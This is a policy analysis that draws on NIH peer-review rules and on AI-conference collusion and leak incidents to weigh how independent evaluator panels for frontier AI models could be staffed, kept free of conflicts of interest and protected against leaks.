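Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce's staff may study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI, the company under review, must also approve each person Transluce sends and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. At NIH, a government official screens the reviewers.

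Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because a company's unreleased models may be its most capable. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This lets readers judge how far to trust a reassuring report, though it doesn't reveal what OpenAI withheld. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

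Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. If an employee outside a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

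The limits on conversation matter because employees may know which questions an outsider should ask. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

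### Paying evaluators and keeping secrets

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Independent funding removes the simplest financial conflict, but a developer may not invite back an evaluator that criticizes it too sharply.

Outside assessors can have complicated ties to the developers they review, as Goodfire does with OpenAI. ITHome's Chinese-language article *OpenAI and Goodfire Reach AI Safety Partnership* relays a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026. Goodfire's managers thought the company would be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its tools to several developers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. OpenAI's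 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cool-off periods, but disclosure would not remove any of these interests.

Developers worry most about leaks to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two precautions were under discussion in October: having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The first could discourage evaluators from following up a suspicion. The second is reasonable for individuals, but experienced evaluators are so few that it would leave each company with fewer to draw on.

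Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, even though both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text. The difficulty is partly real, because details of how a company trained a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe. NIH rarely has this problem because study sections do not publish their critiques.

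### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it passed a safety law in 2026. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. California and New York require developers only to describe how they use third parties, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

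McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, which cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The audit is also narrow. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own safety framework and does not evaluate the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. A company that promised very little would therefore pass if it kept those promises.

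Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, which also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. The auditor must follow the developer's confidentiality rules, and no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. Regulators may therefore have to rely on a version from which the developer has removed some of the evidence. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Penalties for violating the law are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

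### Leaks and collusion at AI conferences

Academics already review AI research on a large scale, because the field publishes much of its work through peer-reviewed conferences. These reviewers' record on honesty and confidentiality suggests some of what could go wrong if academics reviewed frontier models.

In 2021 Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described collusion rings at computer science conferences. Authors' names are usually hidden from reviewers, so members of a ring told one another the titles of their papers. They concealed their ties, asked to review each other's papers and gave them high scores. The scheme works because reviewers can bid for the papers they want to read. NIH has had collusion too, but its SROs decide who reads which application.

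The staff of OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to manage peer review, found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities in investigations in 2024 and 2025. Open forms that let people nominate themselves as reviewers make this fraud easier. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 meeting. NIH's Center for Scientific Review (CSR) recruits a similar number in a year, but it has hundreds of full-time scientific review officers (SROs) to check who they are.

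On November 27, 2025, someone told ICLR's organizers about a bug in OpenReview that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (the senior reviewers who recommend which papers to accept). OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but people had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers and circulated them online. One person posted comments on 600 papers that identified their reviewers. ICLR also found that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. It received reports that people might have been exploiting the bug since November 11.

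The organizers froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair. They decided against starting again with new reviewers because the workload would have been too great. NIH did start again when it dissolved its two compromised panels, but each had far fewer applications.

ICLR later reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, and took this as a sign that the response had worked. This is weak evidence, because the new area chairs were working from the restored scores and would probably have followed them as usual even if some papers had suffered. An overall pattern also cannot show whether a particular author lost a fair discussion.

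Other conferences were less exposed. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) called the effect on its reviews "very minor", because reviewers had finished nearly all of them. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs several conferences on language technology, warned that anyone who used the leaked names could face rejection without review and bans of several years. The International Conference on Machine Learning set out rules against collusion, bribery and fake identities in *To Our Reviewers* (2025). It also doubled its donation to OpenReview to pay for staff, security audits and rewards for reporting bugs.

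The security money addresses a weakness also found outside OpenReview. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) reports that in January 2026 an attacker used a flaw in another review website to download about 500 papers submitted to a computer security conference. That breach exposed papers, while the one at OpenReview exposed reviewers' identities. An early leak of a conference paper does limited damage because the paper usually becomes public within months, but a frontier developer may want to keep its training methods secret for years.

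Bans are a less certain remedy. ICLR banned the community members it caught and rejected their papers, but many of the reported cases of collusion, threats and harassment came from people outside the community, who had no papers or reviewing roles to lose.

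## How NIH's rules would work on frontier AI reviewers

A frontier AI panel run like a study section would need academics who understand the models and have no disqualifying tie to the companies that build them. There appears to be no public count of such academics, but data on where AI researchers work give a rough idea of how hard they would be to find.

### How many academics could serve

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching published papers to US employment records. The share in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The study counts about 18,000 researchers in industry for 2011 to 2021. If they were 68% of the total, about 8,500 worked at universities.

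This estimate is crude. The study counts PhD students and adjunct staff as academics, and every employer outside higher education, including hospitals, as industry. Its data also end before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT. But even 5% of 8,500 would be 425 people, far more than a 20-seat panel needs.

Academics who know how developers build and test frontier models are much scarcer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies built 87 and universities built one on their own. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Yet universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, which means many academics study AI without having worked on such a model.

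Those academics could still judge whether a test measures what the developer claims, or whether the results support the conclusion. They would find it harder to notice that a developer had left out a test that any insider would have run.

### How many have ties to developers

According to Akcigit and colleagues, 11.5% of academic AI researchers held more than one job between 2017 and 2021, up from 9.9% before that. The share with ties to technology companies could be lower, because some of the second employers were not technology companies, or higher, because the employment records leave out consulting. Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research lab often let established professors keep a university post part-time. Professors disagree about whether this has become rarer, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

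Joint papers are another common tie. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the share of papers written with industry is rising in most of the five subfields it covers. It counts 950 collaborations with Google Research in computer vision.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) states that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for a big technology company or received its money at some point in their careers. NIH's rules would not necessarily exclude that many, because most of its tests look back only one to three years, so a research award from 2015 would not count.

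The pool also shrinks as academics leave. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers moving to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the period they studied. By the end, it was 6.6% among those under 40. At those rates, about 13% of a panel's members would leave for industry during a four-year term, or 24% if all of them were under 40. On a 20-seat panel, that is between two and five people. The rates include PhD students who graduate and take a job, so they are too high for professors. But a panel would also want the people companies most want to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to academia.

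Developers have also started hiring outside computer science. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026) cites a count by *The Atlantic* of more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, a figure observers consider too low. Anthropic's recent hires include an economist, a theoretical physicist and a philosopher. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that within a few months Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists who study AI's effect on jobs. A panel seeking members from other disciplines could therefore lose them to the same companies.

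How much these ties matter depends on whether a conflict with one developer disqualifies a reviewer from judging the others. NIH normally excludes a grant reviewer only from the application where she has a conflict. An AI panel could do the same for each developer, or it could exclude anyone with a tie to any developer. Suppose 300 academics are qualified, the panel reviews five developers, and each academic has a disqualifying tie to each developer independently with probability *t*. Then, on average, 300 × (1 − *t*) people can review a particular developer, but only 300 × (1 − *t*)⁵ have no tie to any of the five.

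| Chance of a tie to each developer | Can review a particular developer | Have no tie to any developer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 255 | 133 |
| 30% | 210 | 50 |
| 50% | 150 | 9 |

The 300 is a guess, and ties to different developers are unlikely to be independent. A well-known professor probably has ties to several developers while others have none, which would leave more people in the last column. But a strict rule could still shrink an adequate pool to a very small one.

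### Seven candidates

NIH's tests can be applied to AI if the developer is treated as the applicant's institution, the model as the application, and the people who led the work as its major participants. The table shows the results for seven invented academics.

| Candidate | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the developer one day a week | Out of the room | Only a waiver would let her take part |
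| Left the developer two years ago | Probably out of the room | Whether she still has stock or recent colleagues there |
| Co-wrote a company paper with 100 authors last year | No clear answer | Whether 100 authors is enough for NIH's exemption |
| Earned $12,000 this year testing the developer's models | Out of the room | Out of the whole meeting if her tests helped shape this model |
| Uses free computing credits from the developer | No clear answer | Whether the credits count as a benefit to her |
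| Is negotiating a job with the developer | Out of the room | Only a waiver would let her take part |
| Has research funding from a rival developer | Passes the listed tests | Whether the panel treats developers as competitors |

**Current employees.** HHS treats part-time staff the same as full-time staff, so a professor with a joint post at an AI company could not review that company's work. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) likewise treats any company post as a conflict for an academic, whether or not she acts on it. The regulation does make an exception for any large organization with independent parts, which lets a professor at one University of California campus review work from another. A professor who works for a separate part of a large company might claim the same exception. But NIH applies it to universities, hospitals, research institutes and government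 agencies, and two divisions of a company usually share the same stockholders.

No rule disqualifies the **former employee** for having once worked at the developer, but two other rules probably disqualify her. First, technology companies often pay partly in stock, and she has a conflict if she still holds more than $10,000 of the developer's. Second, the regulation treats the known financial interests of a recent colleague as the reviewer's own. People she worked with two years ago still count as recent colleagues, and those who stayed still draw a salary from the developer. NIH's own tests are narrower and depend mainly on whether she worked with a major participant. Under either standard, her ties to colleagues stop counting a year from now, though by then she may know less about how the company works.

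NIH generally exempts "mega-multi-authored" papers from its co-authorship conflict rule, but doesn't say how many authors a paper needs to qualify. The number of authors is also a poor guide to how close a reviewer is to an AI developer. If 90 of a paper's 100 authors work for the developer and the reviewer spent a year in its offices, she has a much closer tie than someone who sent in one test question. An SRO would have to ask what she did on the paper.

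The paid tester's fee is over NIH's $10,000 limit. If she had earned $6,000 in each of two years for the same work, she would have been under it. It is also unclear how the rule applies if the developer paid a testing company that then paid her. The more serious problem is that she may be judging her own work. If the developer changed the model because of her tests, she arguably had a major role in it, and NIH would keep her out of the meeting even if she had been unpaid.

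**The professor with computing credits.** NIH's definition of an indirect benefit covers fees, stock and "other financial benefit". Credits worth $50,000 might count, but they go to the professor's laboratory and she cannot spend them on herself. An SRO could still find an apparent conflict, since a reasonable person might doubt that she would criticize a company that could cut off her research. I expect this case, which NIH's rules were never designed for, to be one of the most common, because universities can rarely pay for computing on this scale.

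**The job seeker.** Negotiating for a job creates a real conflict under the regulation.

**The professor who receives money from a rival developer** would pass NIH's usual check for grant reviewers, which looks for ties to the applicant. An SRO would have to use the reasonable-person test to exclude her. NIH's rules for research contracts fit better, because they generally bar anyone with a conflict over one bid from judging any of the competing bids. If the panel treated its reviews of all developers as one competition, she would be excluded from all of them.

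But the contract rules have an exception that would undo this. NIH can let her judge the bids she has no conflict with if the review needs her expertise and no other qualified reviewer has it. In AI, this would let her review the rivals of the company that funds her, though not the company itself. The exception would often apply in a small field, so an AI panel that copied the contract rules would have to remove or narrow it.

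These results also assume that the SRO knows about the ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* says that a 2024 paper on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. An SRO could easily find posts that prominent with a search, but would be much less likely to find computing credits, consulting or a conversation about a job.

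### Reviewing the same few companies

An NIH reviewer usually has little to gain from any one applicant. NIH receives tens of thousands of applications each year from many institutions, and she may never see the same applicant's work again. A panel reviewing frontier AI would see the same companies at almost every meeting. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025.

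Those companies can also offer a reviewer much more than an applicant can. In 2021, AI researchers at the 99th percentile of earnings made $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 in academia (in 2015 dollars), according to Akcigit and colleagues. Moving to industry would raise such a researcher's pay by about $1.5 million a year. If a harsh review reduced her chance of an offer by one percentage point, it would cost her an expected $15,000 for each year she would have spent in the job. A $10,000 fee from a company disqualifies a reviewer, but NIH's rules would not count this larger expected loss until she started negotiating for a job.

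Most researchers have less at stake. On average, those who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Many professors stay at universities because they prefer the work. But the companies also control access to their models and to large amounts of computing, so even a professor who would never leave has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

NIH presumes that reviewers who meet regularly cannot be objective about one another, so it sends a member's application to a different panel. It has no similar rule about applicants, who do not attend the meetings. An AI panel would have to question a developer's staff, perhaps several times a year, and the two groups could come to know each other just as well as panel members do. By NIH's reasoning, a different panel should sometimes take over. A pool of 50 eligible people might be enough to staff a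 second panel of 20, but anyone who had served on the first would know its members.

A study section ranks applications against one another, so NIH can use percentiles to correct for a harsh panel. An AI panel would have to decide whether a model's risks were acceptable, so a lenient panel would simply approve more models. Its mistakes would also be more serious. A scientist who unfairly loses a grant can apply again, but if an AI panel overlooks a dangerous flaw, the public may suffer, and a false alarm could delay a product on which a company has spent billions.

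Bias towards one's own field would also work differently. In the medical school experiment, the reviewers closest to a proposal's field gave it the lowest scores, probably because they noticed more problems. Such strictness may disadvantage a grant applicant, but a safety review needs it. The Danish foundation's specialists were too optimistic about the projects they liked, which would be a bad trait in someone checking a developer's reassurances. Neither study involved safety, so we can only guess which tendency would be stronger.

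### Leaks and what a panel could threaten

A leak from an AI review panel could lose a company its lead over rivals, as a leaked NIH application can for a laboratory, but it could also show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. The people harmed by those attacks would mostly be outsiders with no say in who joined the panel. Rivals would also learn a lot from a reviewer's file, because developers have stopped publishing much of what a reviewer would want to see. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training data or how long training took for several of their largest models.

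NIH can threaten to cut off all federal funding to a reviewer who leaks. A government-run AI panel could use the same penalty, which would frighten a professor whose laboratory depended on federal grants but do little to deter one about to join a company. Developers would most want to influence the reviewers with the best job offers, who also have the least reason to fear debarment.

Other penalties are available, although these are inferences from how NIH works and not proposals that anyone has tested:

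- A contract could make the reviewer pay damages, but a professor could never cover the loss of a secret worth billions.
- A law could make disclosure a crime for outside reviewers as well as government employees, which would close the gap in the Trade Secrets Act. Prosecutors would still need to prove who leaked.
- The panel could bar members from working for any developer it had reviewed for two years after they left.

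Only the last of these addresses members' hopes of a job with a developer. It would cost someone at the top of the field about $3 million in lost pay at 2021 rates, so the best candidates might refuse to serve. A shorter ban, or one covering only the developers whose models the member had personally reviewed, would deter fewer of them.

A panel also needs power over developers. Unless a law required the panel's approval before a model could be released, the panel's main threat would be to publish its findings.

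### The case for and against rotation

Rotation limits how long a reviewer depends on the companies she reviews. A developer that wins over a permanent official may benefit for 20 years, but a panel member leaves after four. A professor also has a job to return to and does not need reappointment.

Rotation would also spread knowledge. Most academics have no other way to see how a developer tests an unreleased model, and departing members would take some understanding of this back to their universities. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as developers hire professors and students, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what they build. A panel could replace some of that expertise. New members might also question assumptions that existing members had stopped noticing, such as the usefulness of a test that everyone runs out of habit.

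The same features have drawbacks. If a new member needs a year to learn how frontier developers work, a quarter of a four-year term passes before she is fully useful, or half of a two-year term like the one on the EU's scientific panel. What she learned at the start may be out of date by the end of her term. Each new member also increases the number of people who know the developers' secrets.

Serving on a panel could also speed up the move into industry. A panel member would get to know a developer's staff, who would see how good she was. Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language article *Top US Professors Leave in Batches for AI Giants* relays an interview with Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, who expects most colleagues who joined AI companies on sabbatical to stay there. He says it would be very hard to give up a company's computing resources and return to students with little equipment.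 Panel members would have more limited access to the same resources.

In Akcigit and colleagues' data, about 70% of the researchers who left academia for industry stayed there over the next five years, which is indirect evidence that some of the rest came back. Those who return understand the companies better than anyone else at a university. A three-year wait would remove most of the ties that NIH's rules cover, but it would not make them sell their stock. Those who stay in industry write about 65% fewer papers a year, so the public loses much of their knowledge even if the panel trained them well.

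### Three ways to staff the reviews

The designs compared here are inferred from NIH's practice and existing AI reviews. No government has tried any of them on frontier models in exactly this form. The table assumes 20 panel seats or 20 staff. It also assumes that panel members serve staggered four-year terms and never return, so a rotating panel starts with 20 members and replaces five each year for the next 11 years.

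| Design | People with access to secrets over 12 years | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating academic panel | 75, with staggered terms | Members do not depend on the panel for a career | Little time to learn, and many people to trust |
| Permanent technical staff | 20, if nobody leaves | Experience and secrecy | Long dependence on the government and familiarity with developers |
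| Permanent staff with academic judges | Up to 32, if three academics at a time have full access (the first three and up to nine successors) | Separates the testing from the verdict | The judges rely on what staff tell them |

A purely rotating panel would struggle to test frontier models. A study section member can read a grant application at home in a few hours, but testing a model means writing software, running experiments and following up odd results, often for weeks. Few professors could do that three times a year on top of their teaching, and most would end up asking the developer for its test results.

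Permanent staff could do it, and they would improve with practice. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* argues that money is better spent on strong institutions than on individual stars, because a good institution makes its people more productive and outlasts them. Its subject is scientific research, but the argument applies at least as well to a testing body whose staff need to remember what a developer promised three years ago. But it is optimistic to assume that nobody leaves. Government testers have the same skills that developers pay for, and each one who leaves for a company becomes another employee there who knows the secrets. The staff also answer to a government, which may have its own reasons to want a model approved.

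The mixed design gives the secret material to the staff and the verdict to the academics. It might work like this:

1. Staff test the model and keep a record of every test, including those that found nothing.
2. Three academics with full access pick some of the records at random and compare them with the staff's report.
3. The whole panel reads the report, questions the staff and can ask for more tests.
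4. Members without a conflict vote, and the panel publishes its verdict with any dissent.

NIH already partly separates these jobs. Its program staff may not join the discussion of an application, and the HHS regulation bars government employees from reviewing any project for which they have another official responsibility. On an AI panel, the same rules would stop the people who ran the tests from voting on what the results mean.

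The random check in the second step matters because the panel would otherwise see only what the staff chose to show it. Suppose the staff ran 100 tests and left five troubling results out of their report. If three academics checked a total of 20 randomly chosen records, they would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five, and if they checked 40, about a 93% chance. Checking records would not reveal tests the staff never ran, so the panel also needs the right to request more tests.

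The report would still contain some secrets. A finding that a safeguard fails against a certain kind of request is useful to an attacker even without the technical details. Staff would have to remove enough detail to make the report safe for 20 readers while leaving them enough to dispute it. The three academics with full access could tell the other readers whether staff had cut too much, but those readers couldn't check for themselves.

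The pace of releases also favors the mixed design. OpenAI alone released 19 notable models in 2025, about one every three weeks. A panel that met three times a year, like a study section, would have about six OpenAI models to review at each meeting, plus those from other developers. It could not examine each model before release unless developers agreed to wait for months. Staff would have to handle routine releases between meetings under rules the panel had approved, and call an extra meeting when a test result crossed a preset limit.
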